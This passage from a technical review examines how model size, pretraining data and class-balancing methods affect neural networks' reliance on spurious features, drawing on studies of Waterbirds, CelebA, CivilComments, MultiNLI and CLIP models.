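| Penalty | Weight on x | Weight on s | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

As the penalty increases, C rises and then falls. Bombari and Mondelli prove that C behaves in much the same way in high dimensions. They also show, under some assumptions about the data, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore leaves the model relying to some extent on the spurious feature.

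A low C need not mean high worst-group accuracy. In the last row of the table, C is small only because a strong penalty shrinks all the outputs. The weight on s is largest there relative to the weight on x, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would depend on the spurious feature more than in any other row.

Bombari and Mondelli then turn to model size. Their wide model is a ridge regression on p random features, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation, to a random combination of the inputs. They prove that when p is much larger than n, its predictions on new inputs are almost the same as those of a ridge regression on the raw inputs with a different penalty:

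λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ̃ is the effective penalty, the one in the equivalent linear regression;
- λ is the penalty actually used in fitting the random-feature model;
- d is the number of coordinates in each of the two parts of the input, so the whole input has 2d;
- n is the number of training examples;
- p is the number of random features, which is the width;
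- μ₁ measures the linear part of φ: it is the first coefficient when one expands φ in Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs;
- μ̃² measures the nonlinear part of φ: it is the sum of the squares of all the higher coefficients.

Width appears only in the term that contains λ. With λ = 0, the effective penalty is λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) for any p, so a very wide model without any penalty behaves like a linear regression with a fixed positive penalty. Its reliance on the spurious feature is set by the activation, the data and the number of examples, so in this model reliance levels off as random features are added. With a fixed positive λ, widening lowers the effective penalty toward the same floor, which reduces C where C rises with the penalty.

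C can depend strongly on the activation. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, Bombari and Mondelli compared the common activation tanh, for which μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1, with one closer to linear, for which it is about 0.01. By the formula, the effective penalties at λ = 0 are about 0.04 and 0.004. In their simulation, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the more linear activation.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) also find a levelling-off in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, which analyzes ridge regression on random linear projections of the inputs. The analysis covers two groups that may differ in both their inputs and the rule relating inputs to outputs, and a gap between the groups' errors can remain however many parameters the model has.

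The effect of the penalty is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which a stronger penalty improved worst-group accuracy, because that improvement occurred with reweighting. Bombari and Mondelli's theory covers only ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training, worst-group accuracy stayed poor at every penalty they tried.

The proof requires p to grow faster than n·log⁴n, so the theory also doesn't cover how reliance changes as a model becomes large enough to interpolate. Sagawa and colleagues found most of the harm in this transition. The guaranteed match between the two regressions also improves very slowly as d increases. At practical sizes, support for the theory comes mainly from Bombari and Mondelli's experiments, in which an overparameterized two-layer network also kept relying on the spurious feature when trained with little or no penalty.

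### Features that training cannot change

All of these theories fix the features before training starts. Sagawa and colleagues give the classifier the core feature as a coordinate, and the random-feature models keep the random combinations they draw at the start. Training can change only the weights on top. The theories can therefore describe how width affects reliance, but not how a network learns its features or whether a larger network learns better ones. This omission is serious for neural networks. Subramonian and colleagues cite an earlier proof that random-feature models often cannot learn even a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and is a basic building block of most image networks.

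*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a network that does learn its features. The core feature is an XOR, a rule that depends on how two inputs combine and that neither input reveals alone. The spurious feature is much easier to learn. Early in training, the network's weight on it grows exponentially fast and dominates, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the XOR by itself. As the dimension of the inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority. The result assumes an extreme correlation, with a minority share that shrinks to zero. Still, it suggests that a network can come to rely on the spurious feature because it learns that feature sooner, not because of how easily it can memorize examples. A large width doesn't seem necessary, since the training run that illustrates the theorem uses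 a network of width 10.

None of these analyses includes pretraining, which could reverse the preference for the spurious feature. In the simplified count, a classifier that used the core feature had to memorize many points because the feature was wrong for 16% of the data. If a better pretrained backbone reduced that to 5%, the classifier would have to memorize 150 of the 3,000 points, half as many as one that used the spurious feature. By the minimum-norm argument, even a very wide model trained on all the data would then rely on the core feature. Whether larger backbones encode the core feature that much better has to be tested experimentally.

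## Small and large networks compared from scratch and after pretraining

Pham and colleagues compared small and large networks under ordinary training, both from scratch and after pretraining. Some of their series varied depth and others width:

| Starting weights | Depth varied | Width varied |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ResNet, VGG, BERT | ResNet-18, MobileNet, BERT |
| Random | ResNet, BERT | ResNet, BERT |

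VGG is an older family of image networks, and MobileNet is a family light enough to run on phones. The pretrained ResNets had 18 to 152 layers. The pretrained ResNet-18s ranged from a quarter of the standard width to the standard width, so none was wider than standard.

The image networks were trained on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, and BERT was trained on MultiNLI. One CelebA task was the usual one of predicting whether a person is blond. The other was predicting whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Its smallest group, people with earrings but no lipstick, has 4,516 training images, more than three times as many as there are of blond men.

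Pham and colleagues trained every network until it fitted nearly all its training data, then averaged its test results over the last ten passes through that data. Among networks trained from scratch, size made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy on any task. Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, whether the extra size came from depth or width, but size still made no clear difference on the two CelebA tasks.

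The largest gap Pham and colleagues report on Waterbirds is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which had about 18.39% less worst-group error. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a share of ResNet-18's error. Their appendix lists a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds but does not name the network. If it was ResNet-18, then ResNet-152 reached about 58% under the first reading and about 51% under the second. The usual test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the standard error is about two points, and either gain is too large to be test-set noise.

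They also reran the two setups of Sagawa and colleagues with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose with the number of random features and stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. On CelebA, it levelled off near 50% for hair color and near 70% for lipstick as the ResNet-10 grew wider. These results match the poor results Sagawa and colleagues got without reweighting.

The flat results from scratch are unsurprising on Waterbirds, because 4,795 images are very few for learning to recognize birds, however large the network. The small dataset can't be the whole explanation, since CelebA has 162,770 images and larger networks didn't help there either. Hair color may be easy enough that a small network already encodes it well. A larger network would then add little, and low accuracy on blond men would come from how the classifier uses gender. Pham and colleagues did not test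 this.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each series covers only a few sizes and uses a single set of hyperparameters for all of them. If the learning rate happens to suit deep networks better than shallow ones, the result would look like an effect of size. The learning rate was also 0.0005 for the pretrained ResNets of varying depth and 0.01 for those trained from scratch, so the gap between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch could come partly from the training settings.

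Results on Waterbirds depend heavily on the training recipe. Under ordinary training, the pretrained ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues did almost 14 points better than the one Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019. That difference, with the same architecture and dataset, is comparable to the gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Pham and colleagues reported 39.5%, lower than either result.

However, the Waterbirds trend appeared in four series of pretrained image networks, trained with three different learning rates between them. Pham and colleagues also reshuffled the training, validation and test examples, keeping the group proportions, and retrained the networks to put error bars on the trends. One lucky data split or one badly tuned network is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. The experiments can't establish how large the benefit would be with each size tuned separately.

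### Pretrained networks with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues took up the pretrained half of the comparison and added class balancing. They used three methods:

- **Discarding** removes examples from the larger classes once, before training, until all classes are the same size.
- **Resampling** keeps all the data but draws each class equally often, so examples from small classes come up repeatedly.
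- **Class reweighting** multiplies the loss of examples from the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

They call these subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. The larger class is 3.3 times the size of the smaller one in Waterbirds, 5.7 times in CelebA and 7.9 times in CivilComments. MultiNLI needs no balancing because its classes are already equal in size.

They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, for the images and five sizes of BERT for the text. They report sizes from 3.4 to 101 million parameters, although they list the largest BERT at 109 million. They ran each configuration three times. They used no early stopping and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual to see what happens once a network has fitted its data.

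With suitable balancing, scaling raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% for models that interpolated and up to 40% for models that did not. The 12% is in percentage points. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports 69.2% on Waterbirds for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 and 81.1% for the largest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well after the models were large enough to interpolate, but on CivilComments it declined slightly from that point. Zhang also reports a gain of up to 12% on CivilComments between a smaller and the largest BERT. That gain is hard to reconcile with the decline unless most of it came before interpolation.

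The 40% most likely comes from MultiNLI, where BERT did not interpolate at any size. If so, class balancing played no part in the largest gain in the paper, which came from ordinary training of pretrained models, as in Pham and colleagues' experiments. The gain may also be weak evidence about spurious features in particular. The smallest BERT has only 4.4 million parameters, and average accuracy rose with size too, so part of the gain probably reflects larger models being better at the task in every group.

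Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew. The worst cases were on CivilComments, and Zhang reports a loss of more than 10% from scaling without balancing. Average accuracy rose with size in all these cases, so the problem could not be detected from average accuracy alone.

Pham and colleagues found no harm from size under ordinary training, but they did not use CivilComments. A low worst-group score on that dataset does not necessarily mean that a model relies on mentions of identity. Toxic comments make up 11% of the training data and are a minority both among comments that mention an identity and among those that don't. A model that leans toward predicting "not toxic" will therefore do badly on both toxic groups even if it ignores identity. The drop in worst-group score with size may be due more to the rarity of toxic labels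 than to the spurious feature.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet comparison with their own hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the trend with size much more favorable to larger networks. On CelebA, it raised accuracy substantially at every size but left the trend flat. ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve with size on CelebA, so the flat trend there seems to depend on the network family.

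LaBonte and colleagues call the earlier conclusions "overly pessimistic" on their conference poster. That seems fair when the classes can be balanced, which requires no group labels. But it doesn't make the earlier results wrong, since Pham and colleagues studied the effect of model size under ordinary training and reported a benefit on two of their four tasks.

### Why class weights stop working late in training

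On CelebA and CivilComments, resampling and class reweighting worked at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. Discarding data did not cause this collapse.

In CelebA, for instance, nearly every image has a substantial loss early in training, so the loss weights matter. Each blond person counts 5.7 times as much as anyone else, so the network predicts "blond" more often and recognizes more of the blond men.

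The same emphasis makes the network fit those photographs quickly. With resampling, the network trains on each photograph of a blond person about 3.4 times per pass through the data, compared with 0.6 times for any other photograph. Over 20 passes, that is about 67 times compared with 12. Since only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, a large network can fit them using details of the individual pictures. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to this overfitting.

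Once the network has fitted a photograph, the weight on it has little effect. Under the logistic loss, an example with weight w and margin m pushes on the network's output with a strength of w/(1 + e^m):

| Margin | Push with weight 1 | Push with weight 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

A memorized blond man with a margin of 5 has less influence than an unweighted example with a margin of 3, even though his weight is almost six times as large. Once the network has memorized the blond men, nothing in the training data pushes it to use hair color when classifying men. Predicting "not blond" for men still increases the margins of the 66,874 men who aren't blond, so further training can strengthen that tendency and lower accuracy on blond men in the test set.

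Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found across a range of networks and datasets that loss weights matter early in training but lose their effect once a network can separate the training data. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect fades. Loss weights also appear to affect larger models less than smaller ones, according to earlier work cited in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

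The maximum-margin theory is only an approximate guide to the timing. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly, even in linear models. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of networks and found that they had not reached this classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Real networks thus lose the benefit of reweighting the loss long before they get close to it. Overfitting better explains when the collapse begins, because memorizing a small group takes much less time than converging to a particular classifier.

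### Why discarding data helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds

Discarding and class reweighting give blond people the same share of the total loss at the start. They differ in how many distinct images the network has to fit. To equalize the classes on CelebA, discarding removes more than four fifths of the people who aren't blond:

| CelebA group | All data | After discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 12,550 |
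| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Blond share of men | 2.0% | 10.6% |

Sagawa and colleagues' counting argument may explain why this lasts. A network that calls every man "not blond" has to memorize the 1,387 blond men, with or without discarding. If hair color gave the wrong label for 4% of men, a network that relied on it would have to memorize about 2,730 men in the full data but only 524 after discarding. The gender shortcut would therefore require less memorization on the full data, and hair color would require less on the reduced data. The 4% is illustrative, but any value between 2.0% and 10.6% gives the same reversal. Because discarding changes the training set itself, its effect does not fade as the training loss approaches zero.

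Waterbirds is different because each class has its own small group. Discarding has to shrink the landbirds by a factor of 3.3, and that includes the few landbirds on water:

| Waterbirds group | All data | Classes equalized | Groups equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
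| Waterbird share of images on water | 85% | 95% | 50% |

Equalizing the classes discards more than half the data and makes a water background stronger evidence for a waterbird, because 95% of the images with water now show one, up from 85%. LaBonte and colleagues found that accuracy on landbirds on water fell sharply. The background still matches the label in 95% of all images, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect the network to rely on it less.

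The damage seems to come from keeping 56 landbirds on water alongside 1,057 landbirds on land. The small number of landbirds on water cannot be the whole problem, because cutting every group to the same size leaves just as few of them, and Hill and colleagues found that this works well on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues had also reached 89.1% with only 56 images per group.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise, which they call mixture balancing. It discards part of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 2 to 1, and equalizes the rest by resampling. The network then sees more of the larger class than with discarding alone and repeats the smaller class less often than with resampling alone. The best method differed by dataset:

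| Dataset | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | discarding | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

Which method counts as "suitable balancing" therefore depends on the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues could identify it without group labels by choosing the method with the highest worst-class validation accuracy, which led to the same choices as using worst-group accuracy. Resampling alone reached 79.9% on Waterbirds, so the choice between it and the mixture mattered little there.

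### Comparison with the reweighted widening result

The late collapse closely resembles what Sagawa and colleagues saw when they widened a reweighted network. They compared networks of different widths after a fixed number of passes through the data, whereas LaBonte and colleagues followed a network of fixed size during training. Extra width and extra training both let a network fit every minority example, after which reweighting no longer protects the minority. Discarding data avoids the problem in both cases, provided it makes the groups more equal in size.

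The comparison has two gaps. First, Sagawa and colleagues equalized groups, while LaBonte and colleagues equalized only classes. On CelebA, group weights make a blond man count about 52 times as much as a woman who isn't blond, so they might stay effective longer than class weights of 5.7. Second, the CelebA networks that Sagawa and colleagues widened were almost certainly trained from scratch, and pretraining might have prevented the failure.

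Hill and colleagues closed both gaps by fine-tuning pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and BERT, with groups equalized by resampling or reweighting. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy again fell sharply during training with either method. Reweighting also failed on MultiNLI and caused a mild decline on Waterbirds. So neither stronger weights nor pretraining prevents the collapse, but early stopping can, which fits the good results Idrissi and colleagues got from reweighting.

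Hill and colleagues also examined what the collapsed networks had learned. On CelebA, class reweighting left ResNet-50 with very poor worst-group accuracy. When they froze the network and fitted a new final layer on held-out data with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy recovered to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. The representation must still have contained enough information about hair color, so the collapse came mainly from how the final layer used it. This experiment used only one network size, so it doesn't show whether widening leaves the representation equally intact.

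### The training objective and pretraining

The results on size fall into six combinations of training method and starting weights. The table gives the effect of a larger network on worst-group accuracy, leaving out the models with random features:

| Training method | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no clear effect | higher on MultiNLI; higher or flat on Waterbirds; flat on CelebA; flat or lower on CivilComments |
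| Resampling or reweighting | lower on CelebA (groups) | lower on CivilComments (classes) |
| Discarding | higher on CelebA (groups) | higher on CelebA with ConvNeXt-V2 (classes) |

The harm that Sagawa and colleagues found comes from the training objective. Larger networks trained from scratch did worse only under reweighting, which helped small networks. Pretraining does not remove this harm, since large pretrained BERT models also collapsed on CivilComments when the balancing was unsuitable.

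Pham and colleagues found that larger networks improved only when they started from pretrained weights. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The benefit appeared on two of four tasks, and it did not recur in the unbalanced ConvNeXt-V2 models on Waterbirds. The learning rates also differed, which leaves some doubt about how much of the contrast comes from pretraining itself.

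So the two original findings do not contradict each other. A direct test would be to train pretrained networks of many widths to interpolation with reweighted groups, then compare their worst-group accuracy. Neither paper includes that experiment.

In one rerun on Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues trained only the final layer of each ResNet and left the pretrained part frozen. With balanced classes, larger networks still tended to do better. Since this training could not have improved the features, the larger networks probably learned to encode birds better during pretraining. However, the final layer also has more inputs in the deeper networks, 2,048 compared with 512 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

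The CelebA results suggest the opposite. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy at every ResNet size, while size had little effect. The same backbones could support much more accurate classification of blond men than ordinary training produced, so the low accuracy on this group came mostly from how the classifier used the features.

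## The same backbones pretrained on more or less data

Pham and colleagues saw a benefit from size only in networks that started from pretrained weights. That benefit might also depend on how much data the networks saw in pretraining. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining data, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared networks of several sizes, each pretrained once on ImageNet-1k (the standard ImageNet, with 1.3 million images) and once on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images and many more categories). They fine-tuned every network on Waterbirds with ordinary training.

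Half of the networks are ResNets from a published collection called Big Transfer. The others are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard width | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-101, standard width | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
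| ResNet-50, triple width | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |

Only comparisons within a family are informative about size, because the ResNets and the transformers had different learning rates and numbers of training steps. In both families, the largest network performed best when pretrained on the larger dataset but not when pretrained on the smaller one.

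### Tripling the width of a ResNet-50

The two ResNet-50s have the same number of layers, but one has three times as many channels per layer and about nine times as many weights. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same 4,795 images, with the same learning rate, for 500 steps. This is the closest available test of widening an ordinary pretrained network on fixed fine-tuning data. Sagawa and colleagues also widened a network, but it almost certainly started from random weights, and Pham and colleagues used pretrained ResNet-18s that were never wider than standard.

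This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of extra capacity during fine-tuning, because the wide network was also wide during pretraining and may have started with better features. It also includes only two widths, so it doesn't show what happens between them.

After ImageNet-21k pretraining, tripling the width raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.6 points for the standard network and 1.0 for the wide one, so the gain is well outside the variation between runs. After ImageNet-1k pretraining, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, but Ghosal and colleagues give no spread for those networks. The test set has only 642 waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, so the fall could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the extra width did not help in this case, rather than that it did harm.

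### More families of networks

In a journal version with the same title, Ghosal and Li (2023) added two newer families of transformers, DeiT-III and Swin, and the convolutional ConvNeXt. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows, from the smallest network to the largest:

| Family | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 65.1%, 69.8%, 69.6% | 76.2%, 80.8%, 82.5% |
| Swin | 50.7%, 62.5%, 61.7% | 78.5%, 83.2%, 87.5% |
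| ConvNeXt | 63.2%, 67.6%, 66.1% | 69.6%, 74.2%, 76.7% |

Every increase in size improved worst-group accuracy with the larger dataset, but with the smaller one the middle network was best in all three families, as it was in the two families from 2022. Ghosal and Li also tested two kinds of transformer pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, and the second-largest network was again the best. In these seven families, the last increase in size lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.2 to 4.6 points. Most of these losses are too small to mean much individually, but a loss in all seven is hard to attribute to chance.

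Even with the smaller dataset, the largest network beat the smallest in six of the seven families. The exception was the tripled ResNet-50, which did worse than the smallest network in its family. Swin gained 11 points from smallest to largest with ImageNet-1k, compared with 9 with ImageNet-21k. More pretraining data seems mainly to extend the range of sizes over which growth improves results.

Ghosal and Li trained the 2022 architectures on Waterbirds without any pretraining, and all of them had a worst-group accuracy close to 0%, whatever their size.

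The memorization argument may explain the pattern. Under that argument, a network trained on Waterbirds should rely on the bird over the background only if the bird features give the wrong label for fewer than 5% of the training images. Pretraining on more data could lower the error rate below 5%, but none of these experiments measured it, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The gain from width also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Ghosal and Li repeated the ImageNet-21k experiments with a quarter and a tenth of Waterbirds, keeping the group proportions:

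| Share of Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | ResNet-50, standard to triple width | DeiT-III, small to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 75.1% to 80.5% | 76.2% to 82.5% |
| A quarter | 13 | 63.1% to 62.1% | 63.7% to 71.7% |
| A tenth | 5 | 49.3% to 52.2% | 54.9% to 60.6% |

A larger DeiT-III still helped, but the benefit of a wider ResNet mostly disappeared. With so few minority images, the results may depend heavily on which ones happen to remain.

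The CelebA results are inconclusive because size appears harmful in one version of the paper and helpful in the other. The label in these experiments was gray hair rather than blond hair, and 80% of the gray-haired people are men. After ImageNet-1k pretraining, the three ResNets, in the order of the first table, scored 90.9%, 90.2% and 88.3% in the 2022 paper but 83.1%, 84.9% and 88.3% in the journal version.

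### A perfect fit does not imply harmful memorization

In the 2022 paper, every network pretrained on ImageNet-21k except the tiny transformer classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The tiny transformer reached 81.6% accuracy on its worst training group, so part of its low test accuracy comes from failing to learn the training data. In the journal version, the networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k also fitted every training group perfectly.

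Networks with identical training accuracy therefore had very different test results. The smallest Swin with ImageNet-1k pretraining reached 50.7% accuracy on its worst group, while the base transformer with ImageNet-21k pretraining reached 89.3%. Interpolation was part of the failure in the reweighted experiments, but a pretrained network can interpolate and still classify most minority examples correctly.

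Longer training did no harm either. The small transformer's test accuracy on the minority kept improving until about 50 passes through the data, about 20 passes after average accuracy had levelled off. LaBonte and colleagues saw a late collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, but they had rebalanced the classes, while this network had ordinary training on Waterbirds.

### Changing the background behind the same bird

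Ghosal and colleagues also measured reliance more directly, by pasting each bird onto both a water background and a land background. Their *consistency measure* is the share of correctly classified images for which the prediction stays the same when the background changes. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, and one that ignored it would score 100%.

Tripling the width of the ResNet-50 lowered consistency slightly after ImageNet-1k pretraining, from 78.7% to 77.8%, but raised it from 88.9% to 92.9% after ImageNet-21k pretraining. Going from the tiny to the base transformer raised consistency from 71.1% to 71.9% after ImageNet-1k pretraining and from 77.6% to 93.9% after ImageNet-21k pretraining. So the larger networks did better in the worst group at least partly because the background changed their predictions less often.

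They could have done this without giving the background less weight. If a network roughly adds up evidence from the bird and the background, stronger evidence from the bird can keep the prediction from changing just as well as a smaller weight on the background can. Consistency measures reliance on the background relative to how well the network recognizes the bird, so it can't separate the two explanations.

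The absolute figures may also be too high. The evaluation used 11,788 pairs, which is the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined. If the pairs cover all those birds, the networks saw 41% of them during fine-tuning.

### Other differences between the two versions

ImageNet-21k has more categories than ImageNet-1k as well as more images, and its categories may include many of the species in Waterbirds. If so, pretraining would have taught the networks to recognize those species. The benefit would then come from relevant data and might not carry over to a task that ImageNet-21k covers less well.

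The ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k versions of the transformers differed in data augmentation (random changes to the training images) as well as in pretraining data. The choice of augmentation can matter more than model size. When Ghosal and Li varied the augmentation used in fine-tuning, the worst-group accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21k pretraining ranged from 40.8% to 78.8%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered that model's worst-group accuracy by 12 points but raised the small DeiT-III's by 3.

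The base transformer was also fine-tuned for 2,000 steps, twice as many as the smaller ones. This probably matters little, because even 1,000 steps is about 107 passes through Waterbirds, and the small transformer stopped improving after 50 passes.

### Frozen backbones

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, varied model size and pretraining data. They froze each backbone and used ordinary training to fit only a linear classifier on Waterbirds. They also tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights separately for each backbone, which removes one of the doubts about the fine-tuning experiments.

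After pretraining on ImageNet, size had a limited effect. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% for ResNet-18 to 69.7% for ResNet-50, then fell to 67.1% for ResNet-152. The other pretraining set was SWAG, a much larger collection of images labeled by their hashtags. The largest transformer, pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, achieved the best result in the paper, 90.1%.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that size matters much more after SWAG pretraining. But their largest backbones exist only in SWAG versions, which exaggerates the contrast. Four backbones appear with all three kinds of pretraining, two of them from the convolutional family RegNetY:

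| Backbone | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY, 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY, 32GF (larger) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Transformer, base | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Transformer, large | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |

The larger RegNetY gained 2.2 to 2.6 points over the smaller one, whatever the pretraining data. For the transformers, the gain from size grew with more pretraining data, from 1.4 points to 4.1 and then 9.3. These matched results support an interaction between size and pretraining data for transformers but not for convolutional networks, unlike the results of Ghosal and colleagues. However, the RegNetY comparison covers only one step in size, and the standard deviations are one to two points.

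Ghosal and Li ran a similar test on their ImageNet-21k ResNets. With the backbone frozen, the standard ResNet-50 reached 62.1% and the triple-width one 68.3%. This 6.2-point gap is close to the 5.4-point gap after full fine-tuning, which suggests that the wide network's advantage was already present in its pretrained features. But the wide network also gives the linear classifier three times as many inputs, which could account for some of the gap. Fine-tuning added 12 or 13 points at either width. In both studies the linear classifier learned from the unbalanced groups, so its accuracy reflects reliance on the background as well as the quality of the bird features.

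### CLIP models without fine-tuning

CLIP models learn from images with captions, mostly from the web. They can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo". *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called CounterAnimal. It shows each of 45 kinds of animal against one background on which CLIP does well and another on which it does badly, with 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs in total. One model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

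Accuracy on the hard photographs is the nearest equivalent to worst-group accuracy here. The drop from the easy photographs, in points, is in parentheses:

| Pretraining data | Base transformer (ViT-B/16) | Large transformer (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 52.2% (20.9) | 63.3% (17.6) |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 53.2% (20.0) | 66.3% (16.0) |
| OpenAI's own data | 56.6% (16.5) | 70.3% (15.1) |
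| DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 64.2% (16.1) | 79.9% (9.4) |
| DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 70.6% (14.4) | 80.6% (10.2) |

The larger backbone did better with every pretraining dataset. It also uses slightly smaller patches, which may help on their own, but the trend continued among models with the same patch size. With pretraining on the larger LAION dataset, the drop shrank from 16.0 points for the large transformer to 10.6 for the biggest model tested.

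These results disagree with the Waterbirds studies about the effect of the amount of data. Pretraining on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by less than two points for either backbone, while filtered data helped much more. The LAION comparison is even biased toward the larger dataset, because Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds using the errors of a model trained on the smaller one. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs was more sensitive to backgrounds on Waterbirds than a modified version trained on 12 million, though the training methods also differed.

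The difference probably comes from where the models learn the spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds experiments, they learn it from the fine-tuning set, and pretraining mainly supplies knowledge about birds. A CLIP model without fine-tuning learns its correlations in pretraining, and a larger sample of the web still shows most polar bears on snow. More data may also have stopped helping at that scale, since even the smaller LAION dataset is about 30 times the size of ImageNet-21k.

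CounterAnimal measures reliance less directly than the paired backgrounds of Ghosal and colleagues, because its easy and hard photographs show different animals. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that a fall in accuracy need not come from the background and that high accuracy does not prove that a model uses the animal. *From What to How* (2025) instead measured how well CLIP models separate true images of a class from images that only share a spurious feature with it. Larger models did better, but they were also better at rejecting images of unrelated classes, so some of the improvement reflects better recognition in general.

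Large backbones also remain vulnerable after fine-tuning. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a large CLIP transformer on ImageNet. Adding firefighters to generated pictures of peafowl reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 5.3%, and its usual mistake was "fire truck".

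## Widening a network and then retraining its last layer

When a network is tested with its original final layer, its worst-group accuracy depends on both how well it represents the core features and how much it relies on spurious ones. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, separated the two by training networks in the ordinary way and then correcting only the classifier. They found that, in certain settings, the bias of large models against small groups can lie in the classification layer alone, rather than in the representation. After correction, greater model complexity could improve worst-group accuracy.

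### Two corrections

Menon and colleagues first mapped the trained networks' representations, or embeddings, in two dimensions, using a method that places similar examples close together. The groups formed reasonably distinct clusters. The networks' output scores also differed between groups by a consistent shift. Each of these observations suggests a correction.

If the embeddings distinguish the groups, a better classifier on the same embeddings may be enough. The first correction is therefore to retrain the last layer, for instance on data with most examples from the large groups removed.

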